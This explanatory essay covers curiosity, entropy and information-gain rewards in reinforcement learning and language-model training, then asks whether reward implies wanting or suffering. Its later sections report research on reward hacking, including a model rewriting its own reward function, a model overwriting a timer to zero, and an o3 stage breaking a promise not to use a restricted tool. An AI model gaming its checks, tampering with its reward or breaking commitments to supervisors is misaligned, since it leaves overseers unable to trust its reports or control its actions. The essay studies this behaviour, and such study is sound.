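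Friston and colleagues (2020) use a game with three arms as their main example. Either the left or the right arm wins and the other loses, and a player who chooses one of them cannot switch to the other. The centre arm gives no reward but reveals which one wins. They point out that every fixed sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, so a player who compares such sequences by payoff has no reason to choose the centre unless the comparison also includes an information term.

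A player who can plan ahead doesn't need that term. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds, with +1 per round on the winning arm and −1 on the losing one. Choosing a side blindly has an expected total of 0. Choosing the centre first and then the side it indicates brings +9. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that some reinforcement learning methods plan in this way. An explicit bonus for information is most useful to an agent that can't plan far enough ahead to take the information's value into account, much as a reward for drinking helped Singh and colleagues' agents to eat. The bonus can also lead an agent to seek facts that are useless for its task.

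### Changing colours in a maze

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, tested whether an information term keeps agents away from noise. They simulated a duck that sees an 8-by-8-pixel image of what is in front of it. In the first maze, which was T-shaped, a nearby exit on the left always gave a reward of +1. A harder exit on the right gave 0 or +10 with equal probability, averaging 5. A duck that settled for the first exit it found would miss the better one.

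Tinker and colleagues compared two kinds of curiosity. One was the familiar bonus for prediction error. The other, *hidden-state curiosity*, compares two estimates of the situation, one made before the observation and one made after it, and rewards the distance between them. They combined each kind with a reward for action entropy, tested each alone, and added agents with action entropy only and agents with neither, for six types in all. They trained 360 agents of each type for 500 episodes. They then repeated the training with walls near the worse exit that changed colour at random on every step:

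| Type of agent | Reached the better exit | Effect of the changing walls |
|---|---|---|
| No intrinsic reward | Least often | Not the focus of the comparison |
| Action entropy only | As often or more | Not the focus of the comparison |
| Prediction-error curiosity | As often or more | Significantly worse |
| Hidden-state curiosity | As often or more | No harm found |
| Action entropy and prediction-error curiosity | Among the most often | Significantly worse |
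| Action entropy and hidden-state curiosity | Among the most often | No harm found |

Some of the agents with prediction-error curiosity and action entropy walked in circles, watching the walls. (As printed, the formula for prediction-error curiosity rewards good predictions, so a minus sign has probably gone missing. The text and the circling both fit a reward for bad ones.)

In a second experiment, the agents moved through three mazes of increasing size, and the correct exit changed sides each time. Agents without intrinsic rewards often kept going to the old side. Agents with hidden-state curiosity soon stopped choosing the wrong exits, with or without the changing walls. Agents with only prediction-error curiosity did worse with the changing walls in all three mazes, and those that also had action entropy did worse in two.

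The most successful agents sought information while raising the entropy of their actions. These aims do not conflict, because varied actions helped the agents find new parts of the maze by chance, and curiosity led them back to what they could learn from.

The comparison between the two kinds of curiosity is less well controlled. Tinker and colleagues gave both the same weight but capped hidden-state curiosity at 1 per step, and they report no such cap for prediction error. An agent can more easily ignore a small bonus than a large one, so the cap may explain part of hidden-state curiosity's resistance to noise. Capping both would test this. They also say they found their settings through extensive trial and error, so another designer might need a similar search.

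The type of noise probably matters too. The walls changed colour at random on every step, so the colours at one moment did not help predict the next. The agent's model incurs a penalty for storing details that do not improve its predictions, which favoured leaving the colours out. If each colour had lasted ten steps, remembering it would have improved the next nine predictions. Each new colour could then have brought another information gain, and the walls might have attracted the agent again.

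The fair coin has the same ambiguity. An agent that tosses it learns which face is up but nothing about the coin itself. An agent rewarded for learning about its current situation could keep looking, while one rewarded for learning how the world works would stop. Tinker and colleagues describe an earlier design by Kawahara and colleagues that, like VIME, rewards learning how the world works. The Kawahara design needs far more computation than Tinker and colleagues' design.

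### Maximising entropy under constraints

Kiefer reverses the usual slogan and argues that intrinsic motivation is entropy *maximisation*, subject to constraints. This can look like a flat contradiction of Friston, but the algebra allows both descriptions. Replacing information gain with the difference derived earlier gives

$$-G=H(O)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(o\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(o)\big]$$

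An agent that lowers *G* raises the entropy of its observations, provided that those observations fit its preferences and their hidden causes explain them. The agent will seem to seek variety if we focus on the entropy, and order if we focus on these two conditions.

Kiefer finds the same pattern in *empowerment*, the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry to its later observations. It equals the entropy of the observations minus the entropy that remains once the actions are known, when the actions are chosen to make this difference as large as possible. Suppose an agent has four buttons that each turn a lamp a different colour. It can choose any of the four colours, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If the lamp changed at random among the four colours regardless of the buttons, the entropy of the colours would still be 2 bits, but the agent's empowerment would be zero.

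Empowerment and curiosity are different motives, despite their similar form. An agent that already understands the lamp can learn nothing from it, but the lamp still gives it 2 bits of empowerment. The fixed coin offers 1 bit of information before its first toss but no empowerment, because the agent cannot affect how it lands. A curious agent would therefore go to the coin, while one seeking empowerment would go to the lamp. "Entropy maximisation under constraints" covers both, but the designer's choice of constraint determines the behaviour.

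The *maximum occupancy principle*, proposed by Moreno-Bote and colleagues, is a harder case. It holds that animals aim to keep a wide variety of actions and states open. Its objective is a weighted sum of the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the states that follow. If the weight on states is positive, the agent favours the fair coin, because its result is always uncertain. If the weight is negative, the agent prefers predictable results and behaves more like an empowered one. Kiefer notes that the original experiments mostly set this weight to zero, which leaves only action entropy.

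In those experiments, agents avoid death because a dead agent can do nothing, so its entropy is zero from then on. Kiefer objects that real death raises entropy, since a body decays and mixes with its surroundings. An agent that maximised entropy without constraint ought to find death attractive. He concludes that these agents depend on a hidden constraint, the line their designers drew between the agent and its environment.

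He is right that the line matters, but this is a problem only for a theory that claims to use no constraints. If the weight on states is zero, the objective depends only on the choices available to the agent, and decay does not add to those choices.

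## Curiosity and confidence as training signals for language models

A curious agent in a maze can look for rooms it has never entered. To apply the same idea to a language model, which writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word (a *token*), a designer first has to decide what counts as a state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is added to the text. The reward normally comes at the end, when a program checks the answer or a second network scores the response.

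When a language model adds "seven" to a sentence, the result is always the same sentence with "seven" at the end. The model has nothing to learn about where its actions lead, and all the randomness comes from its own choice of tokens. This removes most of what a curiosity reward encourages a maze agent to learn, such as what lies behind a door. Designers can still reward texts for being unusual, reward uncertainty about the final score, or connect the model to something outside the text that it cannot fully predict.

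Counting how often each answer has appeared does not help, because long answers, like a robot's camera images, almost never repeat exactly. Dai, Song and colleagues (*CDE*, 2025) tried grouping answers to maths problems by a compressed numerical description, but most answers fell into the same group or neighbouring ones, so hardly any counted as novel.

### Rewarding unlikely tokens

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to write responses that score well with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. This often makes the model's responses to the same request more alike. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) tried to restore some variety with CD-RLHF, which adds a version of Pathak's curiosity module to RLHF.

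A small network receives numerical descriptions of the text so far and of the next token, and predicts the description of the longer text. The bonus depends on its error:

$$r^{\text{int}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the token is among the model's top } k \text{ choices}\\[2pt] \tfrac12\lVert\hat{s}'-s'\rVert & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the experiments *k* was 1, so the model's favourite token never earned a bonus. The table gives results for a summarisation task. Diversity is the proportion of distinct word sequences across ten responses to the same request:

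| Model | Diversity before RLHF | After RLHF | After CD-RLHF | Share of the loss restored | Reward-model score, RLHF → CD-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 37% | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 8% | 2.02 → 2.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 36% | 1.14 → 1.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 51% | 3.33 → 3.49 |

The extra variety did not lower the scores. Those scores came from the same reward model used in training, so they could not show whether responses exploited its mistakes. But GPT-4 also graded CD-RLHF above ordinary RLHF on a separate set of questions.

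It is less clear that curiosity produced the gain. Once the model has chosen a token, the next text is fixed, so the network's errors only show how hard the description is to compute. The top-*k* rule also already rewards the model for choosing a token other than its most probable one. Comparing CD-RLHF with a method that gives a fixed bonus for each such choice would show how much the prediction error adds.

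Sun and colleagues say that a text becomes less attractive as the network learns to predict it, as a familiar room does to a maze agent. But they rescale the bonuses by subtracting the mean and dividing by a measure of spread. If every error halved, the rescaled bonuses would not shrink, so a text can become less attractive only relative to other texts.

### Surprising answers and disagreeing critics

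Dai and colleagues' method, *Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (CDE), is for problems where a program can check the final answer. Its first bonus is based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the model found its own answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, the bonus is the average surprisal per token, here with natural logarithms:

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(o_t\mid\text{prompt and earlier tokens})$$

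They add it to the ordinary reward *r*, but with a cap:

$$\tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\right)$$

Suppose a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and that ω = 1, κ = 2 and α = 0.5. If every token in an answer has the same probability, the rewards are:

| Answer | Probability of each token | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
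| Correct, unfamiliar | 0.4 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.9 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Wrong, unfamiliar | 0.4 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 2.45 | −0.50 |

The bonus favours unfamiliar solutions that work, and confident mistakes score lowest. Incoherent text is extremely surprising, so without the cap gibberish would score higher than any correct answer. This is the best-known failure of novelty bonuses for text. Dai and colleagues warn about it and also shrink ω during training so that the bonus matters less over time.

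They argue that the cap is safe because it never turns a negative reward positive, but a negative reward can still encourage a wrong answer when the algorithm subtracts a group's average score, as it did with the social media posts. Suppose the model tries a hard problem three times and gives the last three answers in the table, all wrong. The average reward is −0.66, so the gibberish is 0.16 above average and the model learns to write more of it. GRPO, one of the two algorithms they use, also divides by the spread of the group's scores, which turns 0.16 into about 0.8. Without the bonus, the three answers would have tied and the model would have learned nothing from them.

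A model rarely writes text to which it assigns such a low probability, so the drift would probably start with slightly odd wording. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, the cap would also be 0 and the drift would disappear, but so would the extra penalty for confident mistakes.

CDE's second bonus comes from several critics, which predict the final score from a partial answer. Each critic trains on a different sample of past answers, and the bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions. If three critics predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.24, and if all three predict 0.5, it is zero. Suppose half of the model's attempts from a certain point succeed, purely by chance. With enough examples, the critics should all predict 0.5, making the bonus zero. Perplexity could stay high in the same situation because it depends on the randomness of the model's own choices, which would be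 a version of the noisy-television problem in which the model itself produces the noise.

Dai and colleagues report improvements on four maths benchmarks, including about 3 percentage points on the AIME, an American school competition. That is roughly one more correct answer out of the 30 problems set each year. They found that the confidence of a model trained with ordinary GRPO gradually stopped matching its accuracy, which they call *calibration collapse*. The perplexity bonus reduced this effect.

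### Rewarding certainty

In the same year, other researchers rewarded models for the opposite, low entropy in their own output. A simple version of the reward is

$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

where *H*ₜ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for token *t*. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Shivam Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this idea in the later training of language models, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025). *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), by Prabhudesai and colleagues, reports better scores on four maths benchmarks and one science benchmark, for models of several families and sizes.

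A small example shows how scores can rise although the model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose it can give three answers to a problem whose correct answer is 15:

| Stage of training | Answers 12 | Answers 15 | Answers 18 | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.49 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.16 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward keeps rising while the chance of a correct answer falls from 30% to zero. If 12 had been correct, the same training would have raised the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%. On a test with one question of each kind, average accuracy would rise from 40% to 50%. The designer could have got the same result without training by asking the original model many times and taking its most common answer. Lower entropy in the answers is therefore not evidence of information gain, even when accuracy improves.

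Some of the reported results fit this explanation. Prabhudesai and colleagues found very large gains for models that scored at or near zero before training because they often failed to follow instructions. Such a model may already be able to solve many of the problems and only need to settle on a usable way of answering. Although a model can hardly learn much mathematics from one problem, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* cites a related finding that training on a single problem, with a reward for the correct answer, can work about as well as training on thousands.

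The method depends on confidence correlating with accuracy. Prabhudesai and colleagues, concerned about overconfidence, checked this and found the strongest correlation in the last few tokens of a response, where the answer usually is. Dai and colleagues later found that confidence stopped tracking accuracy even in training that rewarded only correct answers, which is a reason for caution. If a model rewarded only for confidence becomes sure of a wrong answer, nothing in the reward corrects it.

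A certainty bonus also has a version of the dark room problem. A model can earn close to the maximum reward without solving anything by repeating one phrase, because the text becomes almost perfectly predictable. A novelty bonus taken too far favours gibberish instead.

CDE and entropy minimisation can both improve maths scores because they address different problems. A model that alternates between a good method and several bad ones may do better after entropy minimisation, which makes it use its most frequent method more consistently. CDE addresses the problem that a model trained for a long time on correct answers may have settled on one method too early. Its bonus for unfamiliar solutions keeps the model trying others.

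### Training without rewards

In the 1920s and 1930s, psychologists let rats wander through mazes without food. When food later appeared, the rats quickly ran to it, so they must have learned the layout beforehand. Edward Tolman called this *latent learning*. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) claim to have found the same effect in language models.

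In their unrewarded stage, a model writes four answers to each maths problem, and nobody checks them. The training rule is GRPO with every answer's *advantage*, normally its score relative to the group, fixed at 1. The model thus learns to make all its own answers more likely, within limits on how far it can change. A second stage then rewards correct answers in the usual way. These are average scores on six maths benchmarks, in per cent:

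| Model | Original | Unrewarded stage only | Rewards only | Unrewarded stage, then rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without rewards, but the original scores look odd. The 8B Llama, the largest Llama tested, scored 23% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the 3B model scored 46%. The unrewarded stage raised the 8B model's score to 64%. The 8B model could probably do the maths before that stage and lost points because of the form of its answers.

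The training rule itself may explain some of the improvement. As printed, it divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so each token in a 100-token answer gets twice the weight of each token in a 200-token answer. If the model is equally likely to start either one, the rule reinforces the opening of the short answer more strongly, and that opening becomes more common. The stage therefore favours short answers, although it supposedly uses no reward. This could help a model that writes overly long answers, because the researchers cut answers off at 3,072 tokens. Reporting the average answer length before and after the stage would test this explanation.

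Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that the unrewarded stage cannot make a model worse. They assume that better tokens have already become at least as likely, relative to the original model, as worse ones. At the start of training the model is identical to the original, so the proof implies no change.

The two-stage training has a small advantage of 0.4 to 3.1 points. The largest gain, for Qwen 1.5B, comes mostly from solving three more AIME problems and two more from another competition. The researchers list 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-stage models seem to have trained for twice as long.

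They found larger effects in models that operate phones and computers from screenshots. On one benchmark, a 3B model's accuracy in choosing the right type of action rose from 38% to 67% without rewards, while a 7B model's rose only from 56% to 58%. On another benchmark, the 7B model got slightly worse.

The comparison with Tolman is weakest on its most important point, which is gaining information through exploration. His rats saw the maze while they wandered, so they gained information they could use later. A model that trains on its own unchecked answers to maths problems sees only the questions and those answers. It can become better at using what it already knows, but it has no environment to explore.

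### Curiosity from what is already in the prompt

A language model can also improve its predictions through *in-context learning*, which uses examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could replace the slow retraining that learning-progress rewards normally require.

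The experiment used a frozen prediction model, already trained on many environments, and a separate policy that chose actions in a new environment. The proposed reward compares two sets of predictions about everything that happens later, one made with the latest observation visible and one with it hidden. For the fixed coin and the fair coin, this reward matches the true information gain.

The match fails when one state influences the next. Suppose a lamp has two colours and keeps its current one 90% of the time, and the model already knows this rule. Seeing the current colour still makes the next one easier to predict, so the policy earns an average of about 0.21 bits per look for as long as it keeps looking. The slowly changing walls that might attract Tinker and colleagues' simulated duck would have the same effect.

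Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the true information gain in every environment of this kind. They also prove that their own reward approaches the true gain as the sequence of experiments gets longer, if each outcome depends on the action and a hidden fact but not on the current state. A chemist who starts each test with a fresh sample meets this condition. In controlled simulations, policies trained with this reward learned to explore optimally. The result is encouraging for choosing experiments, but less so for an agent on the web, where each click changes the next page.

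*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction error to decide when an agent should look up information, not as a reward. The agent operates a phone and describes the screen it expects after each action. It then describes the screen that appears, and a score measures how much the two descriptions differ. When an app's total score passes a threshold, the agent looks up the app's documentation and keeps a summary for later. On a benchmark of 116 phone tasks, these summaries raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. The lookup resembles Berlyne's specific curiosity, because a gap in the agent's knowledge of one app prompts it to seek information about that app. However, an app that showed a different advert each time would also keep raising the total, although its documentation could not help the agent predict the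 adverts.

### What models choose to practise

In all these designs, people decide what the model should get better at. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let the players choose for themselves. They compared 175 people with five language models from 2025 or earlier, each run 50 times. The players could brew six potions, each from a secret sequence of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, they picked a potion, tried a recipe and found out whether it worked. In a surprise test, they then had to give every recipe and two new ones that they could work out from the others. The people received no payment for learning recipes.

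During the free turns, people got the recipe right 40% of the time on average. They moved between potions, choosing each almost equally often (2.41 bits of entropy out of a possible 2.58), and many rehearsed the recipes they had found by cycling through them regularly. On the test they scored 64% for the familiar potions and 15% for the new ones.

GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their success rate dropped sharply on the test. They tended to pick easy potions and to repeat the last one. A player who tries the 12 possible recipes for a two-ingredient potion until one works, then repeats it, succeeds on at least 133 of 144 turns, or 92%, but knows only one potion in six. Molinaro and colleagues call this pattern reward hacking. That seems harsh, since nobody had told the models to prepare for a test, but the result still suggests that these models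 will not necessarily broaden their knowledge when they are free to do so.

Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned almost every recipe and rotated between potions as people did, but its runs differed from one another much less than people do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, also failed to reproduce people's choices. Asking models to reason step by step improved their performance but changed their goals only slightly, and telling them to act like human participants had limited effects. Molinaro and colleagues found similar differences when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words. Because the models behaved so differently, the single label "curiosity" describes them poorly, even within this one experiment.

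Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were consistent, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two attempts, and models were more likely to choose tasks they had rated highly. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.41.

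Task difficulty could explain much of that last correlation. Counting to a billion got a low rating, and no model could finish it however motivated it was. Nahum and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they kept the task the same and changed the motivation by adding a sentence to the prompt. Promising $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose a task, but encouraging sentences did not reliably improve the work. Discouraging sentences made the work worse, but one of them included the words "no point in trying hard", so a model that simply follows instructions would also have done less.

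### Sampling, predicting and investigating

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that most language-model systems should not be called "curious". Its co-authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed several of the original curiosity rewards. The paper requires a curious agent to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly because it expects to learn from them, and keep what it learned after the observations have left its prompt. An agent in an open-ended setting must also choose its own questions.

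Their example is an agent investigating a new material. It could write many varied hypotheses and test them in any order, which they count as random exploration. A curious agent would run the experiment whose result best separates its hypotheses, then use that result to update them and choose the next experiment. In-context learning can update the hypotheses, but by itself it gives the agent no reason to choose the informative experiment, and the improvement is lost once the prompt is no longer in context.

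The condition about memory seems too strict. A person who forgets each day's discoveries overnight can still be curious in the afternoon. The condition about prediction is more useful, because it separates a model that finds its own wording surprising from one that finds the world surprising. Amayuelas and colleagues reject CDE on this ground, but they discuss only its perplexity bonus. The critics predict how a checker outside the model will score an answer, so they come closer to meeting the condition:

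| Method | What it predicts or measures | Does the signal fade once only randomness is left? | How it changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD-RLHF | Description of the model's own text | Only relative to other texts | Favours varied wording |
| CDE, perplexity | Probability of the model's own text | No | Favours unfamiliar answers |
| CDE, critics | Score from an outside checker | Yes, with enough data | Favours answers with uncertain scores |
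| Entropy minimisation | Certainty of the model's own text | No | Favours predictable answers |
| Phone agent | Next screen | No | Sends the agent to the documentation |

CD-RLHF and the perplexity bonus resemble curiosity mainly in favouring the unfamiliar, and entropy minimisation does not do even that. The critics also steer the model towards what it could still learn, but only during training, so a model trained with CDE does not look for gaps in its knowledge when someone asks it a question.

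Some systems do meet the four conditions. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each result, and chooses actions whose outcomes it predicts badly. AutoDiscovery has a language model rate how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and directs its search towards results that change the rating. People still supply WorldLLM's environment and AutoDiscovery's data, so neither system chooses its questions entirely by itself.

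Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for curiosity that does not depend on what a system's designers call it. The tester gives an agent a choice between two actions that are equally good for its task, one of which would teach it more, and checks whether it prefers that one. The tester then switches off the curiosity signal and checks whether the preference disappears. For the phone agent, the choice could be between two equally short routes to the same setting, one of them through a menu it has never opened.

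## Whether reward implies wanting or suffering

A tester can switch off a curiosity bonus and see whether an agent's preference disappears. People seldom ask for such a test of ordinary reward, because the word seems to imply that an agent trained on reward wants it and that an agent trained on penalties suffers. Both are what Gentner calls candidate inferences, which people carry over from animals along with the vocabulary.

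### What reward does to a policy

The best-known attack on the inference from reward to wanting comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that training on reward doesn't generally produce such agents. His argument concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly:

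$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here *θ* stands for the numbers that define the policy, and the last factor is the direction of change in *θ* that makes the chosen action more probable. The reward *r* sets how far *θ* moves.

Suppose a robot can either put a piece of rubbish in a bin or leave it on the floor. It has one preference number for each action, and both start at zero, so it chooses each action half the time. It uses the bin and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of α = 1, the preferences become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of using the bin rises to 73%. The reward was never an input to the policy, so until the next update the robot will use the bin 73% of the time whether or not a reward follows.

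Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see how much of the inference still holds. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin by pressing a button. Training then strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training has given it no motive to press the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, so a robot that cared about collecting rubbish would have a reason not to.

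He allows for exceptions, because the effect of a reward depends on which thoughts were present when it came. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about friends may become more inclined to see friends, but someone who eats it while thinking how rewarding it will be may become more inclined to act for the sake of reward.

Turner disputes the common reply that, because training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, it should produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, Turner points out, yet people do not generally aim at it. And if an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Selection therefore need not produce reward optimisers, but it still could, because an agent that pursued reward would do equally well in training.

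There are proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these proofs assume very thorough exploration. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an algorithm that met their conditions would eventually send you there to take it. Real agents don't try everything, and one that did would soon destroy itself.

### Agents that calculate reward

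*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. This reply is most convincing for agents that calculate expected reward when they choose, as the kitchen robot does by comparing its stored values. A planning robot can also use a model of the world to predict the reward from actions it has never tried. If it predicted a reward of 1 for using the bin and 10 for pressing the button, it would press the button.

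Turner accepts part of this. He later noted that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, and he describes AIXI, a theoretical planning agent, as explicitly maximising reward. The disagreement is therefore largely about which algorithms resemble the agents people will build.

Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning begins. This complicates Turner's 2022 argument that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so it has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. He acknowledges the difficulty in a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model had repeated chances to alter its own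 reward function and did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also separates reward optimisation from *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Most of what people call "reward hacking" is specification gaming. But the boundary isn't always clear. One reader pointed to a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Whether that counts as tampering with the reward depends on whether the timer is part of the reward function or only feeds into it.

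### Changing what a model believes about its grader

As long as the score rewards what people intended, a model that wants a high score behaves the same as one that wants to do what people intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tries to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its work.

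The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader gives higher scores to one of two coding styles, while the company's leaders prefer the other. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. If the copies write code in different styles, the researchers can tell whether the model follows the grader's scoring or the leaders' preference.

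The opposing preference is essential. In early trials, each document described only one authority, and the models inferred that the others agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders was given a document stating that EU law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leaders endorsed EU law and adopted the style. The two-sided version worked better, and on short programming tasks it correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models had learned to please.

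Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to honesty, using stages of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from before any safety training. In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
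|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Swapping the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the earlier stage and about 68 at the later one. The later stages also sided with the grader more often on coding style, while their preferences among the other authorities changed little. This is good evidence that the training made the model more responsive to what it believed about its score. The honesty figures need cautious interpretation because the later model already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Nearly all of the change came from documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty, which may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

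The later model nearly meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. When it had read that honesty earned the score, it usually left the task unfinished, against the supposed wishes of the company's leaders. But Turner's published prediction also requires an attempt to alter the scoring, which the model did not make, and it may have been honest partly for reasons other than the score.

The method also can't show whether a model values a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. A student who writes whatever the examiner likes may want the mark itself or the job that depends on it. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't resolve this. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning about what its testers wanted it to think was so long and nested that it could be interpreted in nearly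 any way.

Cheating also doesn't prove that a model is pursuing its score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests as ones to skip. It could do this from habit, without representing the grader. In practice, cheating and pursuing the score often go together. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. A second model, which had learned cheating less thoroughly, shifted much less.

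### Wanting, liking and learning

Even if a model pursues its score, it may take no pleasure in it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes three things that the word "reward" can refer to. *Wanting* is the pull towards something, *liking* is the pleasure it gives, and *learning* is the change in what the animal predicts or does. In 1998 Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains. The rats no longer ate on their own, but their faces still showed the normal reaction to a sweet taste, which suggests that they liked sugar without wanting it.

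A person can want something while knowing that it will make them feel worse. Byrnes, in *Emotional valence vs RL reward*, describes feeling this kind of urge to snack or procrastinate. Aydede (2023), in *Pain and Pleasure*, quotes Berridge's view that the pleasantness of sweetness is a "gloss" that the brain adds to the sensation, which explains why pleasure can be separate from the thing enjoyed.

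Q-learning uses the prediction error to update its stored values. These values function somewhat like wanting, because they determine which action the agent chooses. No separate component corresponds to liking. The reward comes closest, but its only effect is to change the stored values. An agent can therefore pursue a score very persistently, or avoid a penalty, without any component that corresponds to enjoying the score or minding the penalty.

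### From a penalty to suffering

The inference from penalties to suffering is easier to judge as a list of premises:

1. In animals, pain makes the behaviour that led to it rarer.
2. A penalty does the same in a learning agent.
3. Anything that does this is felt as suffering.
4. Therefore an agent that receives penalties suffers.

The first two premises are roughly true, so the argument depends on the third, that the teaching role is *sufficient* for suffering. Theories of pain usually support only a weaker claim. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) includes Seymour's model of pain as a training signal, but lists that role only as a necessary condition. Even if conscious pain requires this signal, it doesn't follow that every system with the signal feels pain.

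Aydede's distinctions weaken the conclusion further. He describes a patient in remission from cancer who presses on a new lump under the arm. It hurts briefly, and then the patient dreads that the cancer has returned. Aydede doesn't count the brief hurt as suffering. He thinks the suffering in chronic pain comes mostly from what the pain means to the person. He also points out that pain has its own sensory system, and that bad smells and loud noises are unpleasant without involving it. If a negative reward corresponds to any feeling, that feeling is more plausibly displeasure in general than pain.

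In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Brian Tomasik, who runs the Reducing Suffering website, defends the more modest conclusion that present agents deserve a very small but nonzero degree of moral concern. He replaces the third premise with two claims, that sentience comes in degrees and that the operations these agents share with animal brains are relevant to wellbeing.

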